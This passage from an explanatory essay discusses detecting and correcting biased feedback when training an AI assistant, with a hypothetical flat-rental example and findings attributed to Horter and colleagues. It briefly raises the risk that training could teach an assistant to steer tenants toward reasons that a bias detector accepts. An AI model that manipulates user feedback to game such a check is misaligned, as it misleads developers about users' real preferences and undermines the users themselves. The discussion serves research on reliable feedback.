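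The detector also has to recognize the bias. Compared with ordinary training, the method improved results by over 80 percentage points for the 21 kinds of bias that the detector identified with more than 85% accuracy, but by at most 1 point for the four kinds on which its accuracy was below 55%. Horter and colleagues also created the biased labels themselves, for questions with a known correct answer. Rationalization would probably be much harder to detect, because a tenant could write "flat A was a good choice" either to rationalize the choice or after coming to love the station.

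Changing how the developer collects feedback costs more, but it can supply information that reweighting cannot recover, such as what the tenant wanted before moving in. It also gives the assistant less influence over the labels. If the developer relies on a detector, training may reinforce messages that lead tenants to give reasons the detector accepts. Horter and colleagues also acknowledge a risk of paternalism, because a language model determines whose stated preferences get less weight.

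Correction still makes sense for existing ratings, and the combined procedure could improve it. Horter and colleagues used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find where their detector pointed the wrong way. A developer could run the full procedure on a few hundred flats and compare the blinded verdicts with those tenants' ordinary ratings. The developer could then estimate how far the ratings can be trusted, and for which kinds of flat, before training on any of the older data.
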